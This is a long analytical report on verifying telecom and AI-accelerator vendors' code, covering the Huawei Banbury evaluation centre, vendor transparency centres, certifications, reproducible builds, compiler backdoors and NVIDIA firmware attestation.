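Inspectors in Banbury read Huawei's source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. To show that the binaries matched the inspected code, a property called binary equivalence, the centre had to rebuild each product from source and compare the result with Huawei's official release.

The centre first tried this in 2011 but failed because the source code it had received was incomplete. In its 2016 report, the board wrote that the centre's early work on the problem "shows promise". Late that year, Huawei committed to supplying complete code and build environments, and to making binary equivalence possible for all products. When its engineers investigated, they found that their build process was not repeatable. At the request of the NCSC and the centre, they analysed four products from different parts of the business, which became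 the pilots. By the time of the 2018 report, Huawei and the centre had achieved a repeatable build for one of them, a piece of broadband equipment. The board expected them to finish all the remaining products by mid-2020.

No British operator could install the new version of the broadband product, because it depended on other software versions their networks did not have. Huawei delivered binaries for the other three pilot products during 2018, but the centre had not finished checking them by the end of the year. It had barely started on one and had postponed another to 2019.

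By then the centre had worked out why repeating a build was so difficult. Engineers can do this only if they know exactly what went into the original, including the source files, the tools and their settings. Huawei's build machines still held files left over from earlier jobs. Some of its tools could produce different output from the same input, and many were so old that their makers no longer supported them. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in a 2016 report, but Huawei had rejected its findings.

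The NCSC concluded that showing equivalence was "currently impractical at any useful scale". It advised Huawei to rebuild the whole process instead of continuing to force individual products through it. More than eight years after the centre opened, the board wrote that until Huawei did so, nobody could be confident that the centre was examining precisely the source code behind the binaries in British networks.

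Progress in 2019 was better than that verdict suggested, because the centre verified equivalence for eight product builds. The board accepted this as grounds for confidence that inspectors had examined those specific products. But Huawei was still treating each match as a special project for Britain, whereas the NCSC had wanted equivalence to come automatically from the normal build process. The NCSC doubted that Huawei could sustain the extra work. The board again reported eight builds for 2020 but did not make clear whether they were new. Huawei promised to provide equivalence for every official release of its carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020.

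Even a successful match applied only to the version examined. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each separately. Huawei claimed that all five belonged to a global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this and so could not use the work of inspectors abroad. For the same reason, a foreign operator could not safely assume that Britain's results applied to its own equipment.

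The board also wrote that a verified link between source and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". A perfect match would show that the inspectors had the right code, but they would still have to read it, and the macros showed how misleading the code could be.

These delays are a poor guide to how long the task must take, because the NCSC regarded this kind of match as usual in well-managed software engineering, and Huawei's engineering was not well managed. An AI chip vendor with orderly build systems might do it much faster. But a foreign buyer would have to find out whether a vendor's systems were orderly, and the British government needed years of privileged access to learn that Huawei's were not.

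### Why closer inspection lowered assurance

In its first three reports, the third of which was *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the board told the National Security Adviser that the arrangements had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security from Huawei. In July 2018 it said that it could provide "only limited assurance", and it repeated that wording in its next two reports. The board's verdict worsened while the centre's inspections were improving, with more staff, more complete source code and better tools.

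The main reason is that the strategy assumed Huawei followed good industry practice. Even a centre that completes 39 product evaluations a year can inspect only some of a vendor's products, and every new release changes the code, so inspectors have to generalise from what they have tested. If a company builds everything to a consistent standard, a good result for one product is evidence about the next. The work on binary equivalence showed that Huawei lacked this consistency, so the NCSC could not assume that findings about equipment already in Britain would apply to new equipment. The board warned that a single good build would prove little about later ones.

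Between 2015 and 2017 the board was satisfied with the level of assurance, although the centre could not yet show that it was inspecting the right code. The board acknowledged some gaps, and in 2016 it reported that Huawei's code remained below industry good practice. But anyone who read only its conclusions would have had more confidence in Huawei than the evidence supported.

Outsiders could easily misread the lower verdict too. The board explained in 2019 that "limited assurance" described how far the centre could keep supplying the information that officials and operators needed to manage risk in the long term, not how secure British networks were at the time. The board did not think the networks had become more vulnerable over the year, and it wrote that operators could plan better defences because they knew more about the flaws. The NCSC took the discovery of so many problems as a sign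 that the model was working.

Politics probably explains little of the change, although Western governments were growing more suspicious of Huawei at the time. The board gave specific technical reasons, Huawei's representatives agreed to the reports, and the company accepted the criticism of its engineering.

Thorough inspection can make an AI chip safer while giving customers more reasons to distrust it, particularly if competitors have not agreed to anything similar. A vendor that mainly wants to reassure buyers therefore has an incentive to offer a shallower inspection that is unlikely to produce several hundred findings a year.

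### Dependence on Huawei, contracts and Washington

The centre relied on Huawei to supply the hardware and source code it inspected. Huawei had agreed to deliver hardware within 12 weeks of a request and source code within 30 days, but the auditors found late deliveries year after year. In 2019, five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests were late, and one of the delays held up a scheduled review until the centre's managing director intervened. In 2020, six of nine hardware requests were late. In earlier years the centre had allowed some time in its plans for late deliveries, and the board was satisfied that the 2020 delays had not affected the centre's work. The reports show no sign that Huawei was deliberately obstructing anyone, but a vendor with something to hide could use the same delays to put off a product's inspection until customers had installed it.

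Control over the choice of products was a more serious problem. Under the board's terms of reference, the NCSC alone decided which products were relevant to national security. In 2020, however, uncertainty about a new telecoms security bill led to what the board described only as "a contractual matter", which in practice limited the NCSC's choice. The board objected four times in the same report, writing that neither law nor practical obstacles should constrain that choice. It recorded that Huawei understood its position, but not that Huawei agreed with it. The letter giving the centre's head authority over money, hiring and purchasing also lapsed on 21 December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it.

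The United States, which was not a party to the arrangement, could also interfere with the centre's work. In May 2019 it placed Huawei and its British subsidiary on the Entity List, a register of organisations to which American companies may not freely export. The centre belonged to that subsidiary, so the sanctions applied to the inspectors too. In some cases the centre received testing tools and equipment late or not at all. On 1 November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which was not on the list. The board said this was the only option that would keep the centre running.

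The sanctions also led Huawei to begin replacing American components with parts designed elsewhere, and the centre started examining the modified products in late 2019. It expected to need more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence, which might reduce the number of products it could examine. A foreign centre set up to inspect American AI chips could be even more vulnerable to US restrictions, which might cover the tools, the design files and the chips.

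Finding inspectors was another constraint. Recruits had to be British nationals with rare technical skills who could pass the vetting and were willing to work in Banbury. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, and one withdrew before starting. In 2017 the centre had to remove three people who failed their vetting after they had begun work. During the pandemic, staff could still do their core work only inside the secure building, and the number of product evaluations fell to 24 in 2020. Britain had a large intelligence agency to draw on and a vendor willing to pay, but many countries that want to buy AI chips have neither.

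### The end of public reporting

The board's seventh report, dated June 2021, is the last it published. Nothing in it suggested that the centre was about to close. Huawei confirmed that the existing model would continue through 2021, and the board had extended Ernst & Young's audit work into 2022. The NCSC still considered the centre essential for managing the risks of Huawei equipment in British networks, and expected to offer better assurance in future if the new telecoms security law worked as ministers intended.

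After the government decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from 5G networks, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products. The board predicted that operators would submit far fewer new products to the centre for evaluation. But older equipment would remain in use for years and continue to need updates.

The public had no right to the reports. Under its terms of reference, the board reported to the National Security Adviser, who passed copies to the National Security Council and a summary to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The adviser could decide whether to distribute them more widely. Foreign operators that used the same equipment benefited from Britain's findings only because British officials chose to publish them.

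The published record therefore ends just as Huawei was due to keep its most important promise. It does not show whether the company went on to provide binary equivalence for every carrier product it sold in Britain, or whether its software ever reached the standard of quality that the NCSC had first asked for a decade earlier.

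## Vendor transparency centres: what visitors may check

Few countries could arrange an inspection centre like Britain's in Banbury. A vendor is more likely to offer a foreign government a visit to a transparency centre, on the vendor's terms. Microsoft began its Government Security Program in 2003, years before Huawei, Cisco and Kaspersky started their own schemes. John Suffolk, Huawei's security chief and a former information security chief of the British government, traced the idea behind the Banbury centre to Microsoft's programme, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei opens largest cybersecurity and transparency center in China* (2021).

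### Who may apply

Microsoft admits only governments and international organisations. Microsoft's *Government Security Program* reports more than 40 member countries and international organisations, represented by over 100 agencies, but does not name them. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003), Microsoft let each government decide at the launch whether to disclose that it had joined, and would not say whether the United States had. A small country would therefore have to ask its neighbours whether they had examined the code.

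Kaspersky opens its transparency centres to state bodies responsible for national cybersecurity and to companies that are current or potential customers or partners. It is still considering whether to admit academics, journalists and independent security experts. Applicants write to the company, which may refuse a request that could cause a security breach. It never admits intelligence or law enforcement agencies that have a mandate or capability for offensive cyber operations.

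Huawei opened its largest centre, in Dongguan, China, to customers and independent testing organisations, and a spokesperson quoted in L'Express said it was also open to governments. Caixin Global writes that the lab Huawei opened in Bonn in 2018 gave the German government access to source code, but Fortune (2019) reported that Huawei's labs in Germany and Belgium admitted only network operators.

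Cisco's customers can pay to use its review service. CIO's *How Cisco is trying to keep NSA spies out of its gear* noted before the launch that US export controls would apply to the service. Microsoft excluded countries under US trade embargoes, such as Cuba, when it started its programme. A review service for American AI chips would probably come under similar controls. Washington could then decide which foreign buyers may check for a kill switch, even though the buyers it trusts least have the most reason to check.

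### What happens during a review

Microsoft typically requires government agencies to read its source code remotely before they visit one of its four transparency centres for deeper analysis. Officials log in to a secure website where they can browse and search, but not change, the code for products including Windows, Office and Exchange. Siew (2016) reported in *Microsoft opens up source code, offers cyber security expertise to governments* that governments could examine the code with their own tools when the Singapore centre opened. This matters because a reviewer limited to the vendor's search tools can run only the searches the vendor has chosen to support.

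*The Cyber Security Transparency Centre in Brussels* (Hugenschmidt, 2023) describes a visit to Huawei's centre in January 2022. Visitors used PCs in small, windowless rooms to read source code that was stored in a data centre in Shenzhen. The Huawei specialist leading the tour said that customers could take as long as they needed. But the centre had no Huawei hardware, so a customer who wanted to take a device apart had to travel to Shenzhen. Huawei states that the centre can run five testing projects at once and that customers can test products with or without access to the products' internal workings.

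Kaspersky offers three levels of review. The lightest, which it calls the "blue piste" after the easy runs at a ski resort, is an overview of how the company develops software and handles data. Kaspersky's experts answer questions and demonstrate a source code review. In the deepest, visitors examine critical parts of the source code. They can see:

- the code of every product that customers run on their own machines (before July 2023, only the flagship products);
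- all versions of the software builds and of the antivirus database updates;
- the scripts that Kaspersky uses to build its products;
- the code of the cloud services that receive and store customers' data.

It is unusual for a vendor to let visitors inspect its cloud code. If a chip vendor gave similar access to the service behind its management software, an inspector would get some idea of what the vendor does with the data, but would still have to trust that the vendor's servers run the same code.

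Kaspersky's visitors can also rebuild a product from source and compare the result with the public release. They have read-only access and help from the company's experts, according to Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers*. The centres in Rome and Utrecht offered only the blue piste when they opened, so the company's count of 13 centres may overstate the number of places where a visitor can study the code. Remote visitors also get only the blue piste.

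Cisco's service is the closest of the four to what a chip buyer would need, because it covers hardware and firmware as well as software. In its FAQ, Cisco (2020) describes a secure facility at one of its sites where customers can review and test all three, although Cisco does not hand over the source code.

All four vendors control the room where a visit takes place, and at Huawei's Brussels centre visitors read code that the company sends to a screen from Shenzhen. Rebuilding the product is the best protection against being shown the wrong code, and Kaspersky advertises that option more clearly than the others do. The public rules of Microsoft, Kaspersky and Huawei do not cover what visitors may publish afterwards. Confidentiality agreements presumably set those limits case by case.

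### What the visits have produced

Kaspersky publishes the most detailed figures, and they are small. Kaspersky (2026) reported 67 visits and seven completed product reviews since the initiative began in 2018, or about one review a year across the whole network. On an earlier page, *Global Transparency Initiative*, the company claimed 60 "reviews" by the end of 2023. That count probably included every visit, since the later total is only seven reviews. If so, the centres received only seven more visits in 2024 and 2025, after 34 in the previous two years.

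Kaspersky has not published what the seven reviewers found, or who they were. Its promotional site carries testimonials from government cybersecurity agencies in Vietnam, India, Indonesia and Thailand, but Kaspersky lists these agencies as participants in its training programme on assessing software. The company also cites a study for the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce in Austria, in which it ranked first of 14 security vendors for transparency and met or exceeded the benchmark in 57 of 60 categories. The study gave Kaspersky credit for offering source code reviews, which is different from checking what the reviewers found.

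Outsiders have found flaws in Kaspersky's products without needing an appointment at a transparency centre. The company pays a bounty to researchers who report vulnerabilities, and by the end of 2023 it had paid about $82,000 for 59 reports. It paid for another 18 in 2024 and 2025. One team earned $23,000 for a flaw that could have let an attacker run programs on a customer's computer with system privileges. The bounty programme has produced a public count of defects and the centres have not, but the comparison is a little unfair to the centres because the programme is open to far more people and pays them.

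Huawei's figures are harder to interpret. L'Express reported around the time the Dongguan centre opened in 2021 that Huawei's sites had hosted 700 customer "exchanges" over a decade, but an exchange could be anything from a product demonstration to months of testing. Bangkok Post's *Huawei eyes cybersecurity transparency* lists regional centres in Germany, Italy, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada besides those in Brussels and Dongguan.

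Huawei has, however, published a summary of an outside review. In 2020 ERNW, a German security firm, examined the source code of Huawei's Unified Distributed Gateway at the Brussels centre. The gateway handles users' traffic in the core of a 5G network. Huawei (2020) announced that ERNW had found the code to be of good quality, and called this "convincing proof" that its 5G core networks were secure and reliable.

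The security consultant Marin Ivezic disagreed in *Does the positive review of Huawei UDG source code quality mean that...*, which goes through the summary point by point. ERNW had looked at one version of one product, and Huawei's 5G core includes several others. That product alone contained about 30 million lines of code. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need 60,000 hours, or about 30 working years, so any reviewer has to rely on automated tools and samples.

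ERNW's findings were also more mixed than the announcement suggested. The auditors found that:

- some unsafe functions remained in the code, though Huawei was generally avoiding them;
- 2.2 percent of the code was duplicated, or about 660,000 lines;
- some of the malformed inputs they fed to the running software made it crash or behave unpredictably, which they considered common for a project of that size and complexity.

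Complexity, a measure of how many separate paths run through a program, averaged 90 per file, just under ERNW's limit of 100. Ivezic notes that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute treats anything above 50 as untestable. The two scales may not be comparable, since Ivezic did not know how ERNW had calculated its figure.

Ivezic's main complaint was that ERNW had assessed how well Huawei wrote and managed its code, but had not set out to analyse it for security. Well-organised code is easier to check and repair, and the review was decent evidence that Huawei's engineering had improved, at least on this product. But it was not evidence about backdoors, because a disciplined team can write a backdoor in well-organised code.

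Microsoft and Cisco do not appear to have published how many visits took place or what visitors found. eWeek's *NATO Signs Onto Microsoft's Government Security Program* quotes Microsoft as saying that access to its code "can help reassure customers" that its products contain no hidden backdoors. Participating agencies may have good reasons to feel reassured. They may also have found flaws and reported them privately through the channel Microsoft gives members to its security teams. But other buyers cannot learn much from knowing only that an agency visited.

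### What the certificates cover

Vendors often cite certificates alongside their transparency centres, and a buyer could easily mistake a process certificate for a review of the product's code. An auditor who certifies a process examines how the company works, and may not read any of the code.

SOC 2 is a framework under which accountants report on a company's internal controls. In a Type 2 audit, they test whether the controls worked over several months, not just whether they existed on a given day. Kaspersky's latest audit ran from August 2025 to July 2026 and covered its antivirus databases, which tell the software what to treat as malicious. The auditors confirmed that the company protects the development and release of these databases against unauthorised changes. This is useful evidence against the danger that an intruder or a rogue employee might slip something into an update. But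 a foreign government may be more worried about a change that Kaspersky's management has authorised, perhaps under orders from Moscow, and the controls would not stop that.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. According to Cisco, a certified company must keep monitoring its own security measures, and accredited outside auditors return periodically to check them. Kaspersky's certificate covers how its systems at data centres in Zurich, Frankfurt, Toronto and Moscow deliver and store the suspicious files that customers send in for analysis. It does not cover the antivirus program on the customer's computer.

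Huawei holds an ISO 27001 certificate too, but an audit designed for telecoms vendors is more relevant to its products. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs a scheme called NESAS in which auditors assess how a vendor develops its equipment. GSMA's *NESAS audit summary* (2025) records an audit at Huawei's Shenzhen base from 22 to 29 April 2025, covering products ranging from 4G and 5G base stations to core network software. The auditors marked Huawei compliant on requirements including source code review and management of its build process. Compliance on source code review means that Huawei has a satisfactory procedure for reviewing its own code. It does not mean that the auditors reviewed the code themselves, which they could hardly have done for so many products in eight days.

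Some certificates concern the product itself. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, a laboratory evaluates a particular version of a product against a written list of security requirements. Huawei had 43 of these certificates by April 2019. Evaluators can test whether the listed security features work, but they may miss a function that isn't listed.

A process audit could help establish who can trigger a control on a governed AI chip. An auditor could check how many employees have access to the key that authorises a shutdown, whether two of them must act together, and whether the company logs every use. These checks would not protect the buyer from a lawful order requiring the company to use the key.

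### What a reviewer could do with a flaw

An outside reviewer who finds a flaw in source code can report it, but could also keep it secret and use it to attack the product's other users. Microsoft lists looking for vulnerabilities among the purposes of its online access. The first two members of its programme were NATO and Russia's Federal Agency for Government Communications and Information, whose work included signals intelligence. Microsoft (2016) confirmed plans for a transparency centre in Beijing.

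Controlled rooms and read-only screens make it hard for visitors to alter the code or carry away a copy, but visitors can still remember what they read. A serious vulnerability may be a single missing check on the length of a message, which a visitor could notice and later test on an ordinary copy of the product.

However, source access may not help a capable attacker much. Intelligence agencies can buy most commercial products and take the binaries apart, and Kaspersky's bounty hunters found serious flaws without being invited to inspect the source. Reading the source mainly saves time, though for a large product it could save a lot. It is hard to know how often visitors have abused their access, because a visitor who found a flaw and kept it secret would leave no sign of it at the centre.

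Kaspersky's ban on agencies with offensive capabilities addresses the risk more directly, but it excludes some of the people best qualified to judge the code. Under a strict reading, Britain's NCSC could not enter a Kaspersky centre, because it is part of GCHQ. A government could send a purely defensive agency instead, if it has one with the necessary skills, but the vendor could not stop that agency from sharing what it learned with colleagues in offensive agencies.

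When Britain's Banbury centre withheld a flaw from Huawei, the company did not know to fix it, so operators in other countries might keep using equipment that the British government knew was vulnerable.

With AI chips, the US government would have its own reasons to worry about foreign reviewers. American companies and foreign buyers use many of the same accelerators and much of the same firmware, so a flaw that a Chinese reviewer found in Beijing might also exist in a data centre in Virginia. A vendor could reduce the danger by showing visitors only the code for the declared control, such as a location check. Visitors could then judge whether that code matched its description, but they could not look for an undeclared function elsewhere in the chip, which is what China's internet regulator asked NVIDIA about.

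## Is the inspected code the code that runs?

Visitors to a transparency centre read source code, but an accelerator runs a binary that the vendor built, signed and delivered. If the binary does not match the source code, even an excellent review examines a different program from the one that runs. British inspectors spent years trying to match Huawei's binaries to its source code and succeeded for only a few product builds.

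NVIDIA's recent GPUs contain a small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), that starts the chip and manages its resources. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the GSP's firmware comes in files packaged with the driver and takes over tasks the driver used to perform on the host computer.

### From source code to a running chip

Suppose that an inspector has read all the source code for this firmware and found nothing wrong. Six steps separate that code from a working chip, and at each of them something could go wrong that the inspector did not see:

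1. Compile. The vendor's build tools turn source code into a binary. The vendor might use different source code from what the inspector saw, or the tools might add something. The inspector can test for this by rebuilding the binary independently.
2. Sign. The vendor signs the binary with a private key, but it could sign any number of other binaries with the same key. The inspector can set aside the signature on the released file and compare the rest with the rebuilt version.
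3. Ship. The vendor sends the file to buyers. One buyer could receive a special version with an equally valid signature. Buyers can detect this by comparing their files with one another's or with a public list.
4. Check at boot. The chip will accept anything signed with a key it recognises, so the inspector needs the boot code and a full list of those keys.
5. Load. A small program, the loader, copies the firmware into the chip's memory and starts it. A dishonest loader could alter the firmware on the way, so the inspector has to match the loader to its own source code too.
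6. Attest. The chip reports which firmware it is running. If the hardware that produces the report is dishonest, the report could be false, and only an examination of the silicon could show that.

The boot check and the loading involve several programs. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence on two generations of NVIDIA chips, Hopper and Blackwell. A security processor starts from code in permanent memory as soon as the chip has power. The driver then gives it the loader's location, a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts the loader, which verifies and starts the GSP firmware. An inspector who had matched only the GSP firmware to its source code would still rely on everything that ran before it.

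The same firmware can also behave differently on two chips. NVIDIA's chips have settings, which the kernel documentation calls "knobs", that change a device's behaviour without a firmware update. These settings control features such as memory error correction and the links between GPUs. Some changes take effect only after a restart. An inspector would therefore need a record of the settings as well as the binary.

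### Rebuilding the file and explaining a mismatch

Suppose a vendor releases a firmware file of 2,000,384 bytes. An inspector rebuilds the firmware by compiling the reviewed source code and gets a file of 2,000,000 bytes. To compare the files, the inspector computes a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The released file's hash begins 7c1e, and the rebuilt file's begins b409. So far, the inspector knows only that the files are not identical.

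The extra 384 bytes are the signature, and that is the right length for the type of signature NVIDIA's loader carries. The inspector cannot reproduce the signature without the vendor's private key, but can remove it and hash the remaining 2,000,000 bytes. The resulting hash begins e35a, which still does not match.

A byte-by-byte comparison then finds one difference, four bytes near the start of the file. In the vendor's version, they hold the number 1,772,442,000. Computers commonly count time in seconds from the start of 1970, so this number represents 9 a.m. Greenwich time on 2 March 2026. In the rebuilt file, those bytes represent an afternoon in June, when the inspector ran the compiler. The build tools evidently wrote the build time into each file.

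The inspector builds the file again, telling the tools to use the vendor's date. The hash now begins e35a, and the two hashes match. When the inspector adds the vendor's signature to the end, the whole file has the hash 7c1e, and the signature passes a check against the vendor's public key. According to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, can similarly use signature files from an app's developer to compare its own build with the developer's version.

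Even if the four bytes look like a timestamp, they could equally be an expiry date, after which the firmware refuses to work. So the inspector has to find every part of the source code that reads them. If the firmware only displays the date alongside its version number, the timestamp explanation is sound.

A reproducible build avoids most of this investigation because, as Lamb and Zacchiroli explain in *Reproducible Builds* (2021), the result does not depend on which machine runs the build. Besides timestamps, the common and well-known reasons a build fails to reproduce include folder names that the compiler copies into the binary, the order in which a disk lists its files, and random identifiers. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) mentions established tools for handling them, including diffoscope, which helps find the differences between two builds, and SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a setting that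 holds the date constant.

The same paper distinguishes a reproducible build from a verifiable one. A build is verifiable only if an outsider, starting with only the published file, can work out which source code, tools and settings produced it. A chip vendor could have a build process that it can repeat perfectly on its own premises but that nobody else can repeat.

This problem is common even among products whose security depends on such a match. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of software for trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that use remote attestation to show customers what code is running in them. For 88 of the deployments, the developers had not published the source code or had not published a reference to compare it with. The researchers compiled 25 of the other 27, but only seven matched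 the reference when built from public instructions. Another three matched after the developers supplied missing details. Outsiders could not reproduce the remaining 91 percent of the deployments.

Some of the causes were almost trivial. A Microsoft framework matched once its developers revealed the name of the folder in which they had built it. Another project's instructions named the wrong version of Linux. Other projects had built-in obstacles. For example, the developers of one blockchain platform signed the protected code with a secret key in a way that changed its measurement. The researchers found no technical barrier that was inherently hard to overcome, and poor documentation caused most of the problems they could diagnose. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed did not treat reproducibility as a priority.

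A chip vendor that wants to make its firmware verifiable could fix such problems, because it controls its own build process. But these results suggest that a vendor may offer attestation without having fixed them.

### A compiler that adds what no source code shows

A matching rebuild does not rule out compromised build tools. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary, with two hidden functions. It added a backdoor to the Unix login program when compiling it, and it added both hidden functions to any new copy of itself that it compiled.

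The attacker has to put the malicious instructions in the compiler's source code only once. The attacker compiles that source, then deletes the instructions. Anyone who later compiles the clean source with the infected binary gets another infected compiler. The login program stays compromised, in Thompson's words, "with no trace in source anywhere".

An infected compiler could do the same to an AI chip's firmware. It might recognise the routine that checks firmware signatures and alter it to accept one extra key. The inspector would find nothing wrong in the source code. If the inspector rebuilt the firmware with the vendor's compiler, it would add the same key, and the hash of the rebuilt firmware would match that of the shipped version.

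*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a test for this that uses a second, independent compiler. The inspector first uses the independent compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result should behave as the source code specifies, though its machine instructions will differ from the suspect binary's because the two compilers translate the same source differently. The inspector then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. This second result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit if the suspect compiler came from that source, and will differ if the suspect compiler contains a hidden addition that the independent one lacks.

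The test depends on several assumptions:

- the independent compiler does not contain the same hidden addition;
- the inspector has the suspect compiler's complete source code and knows how its makers built it;
- the compiler always produces the same output from the same input;
- the computer and software that run the test are honest.

The independent compiler can have faults of its own, as long as they don't make it reproduce the attack, so the first assumption is fairly reasonable if unconnected groups wrote the two compilers. Access to the source code is a bigger obstacle for a chip whose vendor uses a private compiler. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GSP and two other security-related processors on NVIDIA's H100 use RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions. At least two independent compilers with public source code support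 RISC-V, so NVIDIA could in principle build this firmware with tools that outsiders can test.

Wheeler's test covers the compiler but not every tool that handles a binary afterwards. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this by hiding in strip, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished binaries. Anyone who rebuilds the software from the same starting set of tools gets the same implant, so the hashes match. A more thorough defence is to build the tools themselves, starting from pieces small enough for people to audit, which *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) calls bootstrapping.

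A buyer probably has a more pressing worry than Thompson's attack. A vendor that holds the signing key can ship a binary that doesn't match the inspected source, which is much easier than corrupting a compiler and works as long as nobody can rebuild the firmware. Thompson's attack becomes more attractive once rebuilding is routine. It would also suit an intelligence agency that wants to compromise an honest vendor's products without the vendor's knowledge.

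### What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation is supposed to show which firmware a particular chip is running. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each H100 at the factory. At start-up, the chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign a report. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component or setting.

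The customer's software traces the signature back to NVIDIA's root certificate, then compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. To accept the report, a buyer who distrusts NVIDIA must therefore rely on keys and reference values that NVIDIA provided.

NVIDIA says that attestation gives "independent confirmation" that systems are authentic, unmodified and operating as intended. The confirmation is independent of whoever operates the server. It protects a company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider if the provider's staff try to install altered firmware or intercept data on its way to the chip, but it was never meant to protect against NVIDIA itself. Gu and colleagues analyse the system against attackers who, like the provider's staff, control the host computer.

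If NVIDIA hid a function in its official firmware, the chip would still pass attestation. A reproducible build would make such deception much harder, because a buyer could calculate the reference value from the inspected source code instead of accepting the one NVIDIA provides. Wilde and colleagues argue that attestation loses its real meaning without this link to the source code.

A vendor could still build a chip that ran one program and reported the hash of another. It could also issue a valid certificate for a key that was not inside a genuine chip. Rebuilding the firmware would reveal neither. But a false report would require altered hardware or help from the people who issue certificates, whereas a vendor can change ordinary firmware with an update. A reproducible build would at least force a dishonest vendor to use a harder method, and probably to plan it before the sale.

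Attestation also gives NVIDIA some information about the buyer. NVIDIA states that it collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity to provide the service. Buyers would therefore have to send NVIDIA this information before they could confirm that a chip was not reporting on them.

### New firmware after the review

A successful review may soon be out of date. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2*, a set of release notes for its DGX H100 and H200 servers, lists how long it takes to update from version 25.10.1. The next guide, *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2*, does the same for updates from 25.12.2. If the version numbers stand for the year and month, as they appear to, NVIDIA released three versions in about six months. The GPU firmware package went from 1.8.1 to 1.9.0 between the last two. A six-month audit that began in October would have described a version that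 NVIDIA had already replaced twice.

A buyer could respond by staying on the version that inspectors approved, which engineers call version pinning. This is simple and needs no help from the vendor, but the chip keeps every flaw that later versions fix. Pinning can also be hard to sustain, because GSP firmware comes with a particular version of the driver, and new software may eventually require a newer driver.

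A buyer may be unable to return to an approved version after an update. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use confidential computing on Hopper systems that they cannot go back to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier after installing 1.8.0 or later. Vendors often have a good reason for such limits, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall an old version with a known flaw. But if inspectors object to the new version after it is installed, the buyer may be stuck with it. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the company can also revoke the certificates behind its reference values, so an old version that inspectors had approved could start to fail attestation.

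Public logs make it harder for a vendor to secretly send one customer a different firmware file from everyone else's. The vendor would record the hash of every release in a public list from which nobody can delete entries unnoticed, and buyers would refuse any file that was not on it. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes a similar system for Linux software, in which independent monitors rebuild each changed package and raise an alarm if the hashes differ. Such a log costs little and barely delays updates. It would not show that a file was harmless, but a vendor that wanted to sabotage one country's chips with a firmware file would have to publish that file's hash, leaving permanent public evidence.

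NVIDIA already has part of this. The IETF, which develops internet standards, describes an NVIDIA service that anyone can query for a list of reference values for particular driver and firmware versions. An outsider could copy the list every day and notice changes. But NVIDIA runs the service, and without the firmware's source code, outsiders could confirm only that two buyers had the same binary.

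Waiting to install a new release gives reviewers time to examine it. The risk of waiting depends on how often the vendor issues releases and how many contain security fixes. A buyer who waited 30 days after each of the three DGX releases would have spent 90 days running an outdated version. Attackers can exploit that delay, because they can often identify the repaired flaw by comparing the old and new files.

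A sensible waiting rule would need an exception for emergencies, but Simeon Gilding, the former Australian signals intelligence official, warned that an urgent fix is where a hostile state would hide malicious code. A buyer might first install an emergency fix only on machines that hold nothing sensitive, or disconnect the affected systems until someone has reviewed the fix. Both are expensive in a data centre whose owner expects every chip to be working.

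A second signature would give the buyer or a neutral party more control than any of these measures. The chip would refuse new firmware unless both the vendor and the second party had signed it. NVIDIA already does this for two pieces of firmware in its automotive computers. According to its *Authentication and Validation of Binaries*, NVIDIA and the manufacturer that uses the computer both sign the firmware, and the system checks both signatures.

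If updates to a governed chip needed two signatures, the buyer could not remove a required location check alone, as it could with sole control of the keys. The vendor also could not add a kill switch alone. The second party could, however, block an urgent repair, and losing its key could leave thousands of chips without updates. It would also need people available at short notice to judge whether an update was safe, and they would be approving a file they did not understand if they could not rebuild the firmware.

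The second signature does not protect against code already in the chip's permanent memory, and the vendor designs the circuits that would enforce the rule. It is still the strongest of these protections against a vendor that is honest at the time of sale but later receives an order from its government. A public log would complement it by showing whether the second party had approved different firmware for different buyers.

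### What outsiders can rebuild today

These checks can verify little on current accelerators because vendors publish so little of the firmware. The table covers NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips and AMD's GPUs.

| Component | How the vendor supplies it | Can an outsider rebuild it from public source code? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA boot code | In permanent memory on the chip | No |
| NVIDIA security processor firmware | Closed and signed | No |
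| NVIDIA GSP firmware | Signed binary, packaged with the driver | No |
| NVIDIA kernel driver modules | Source code and ready-made binaries | Yes |
| NVIDIA user-level driver and CUDA runtime | Binaries | No |
| AMD GPU microcode | Binaries | No |

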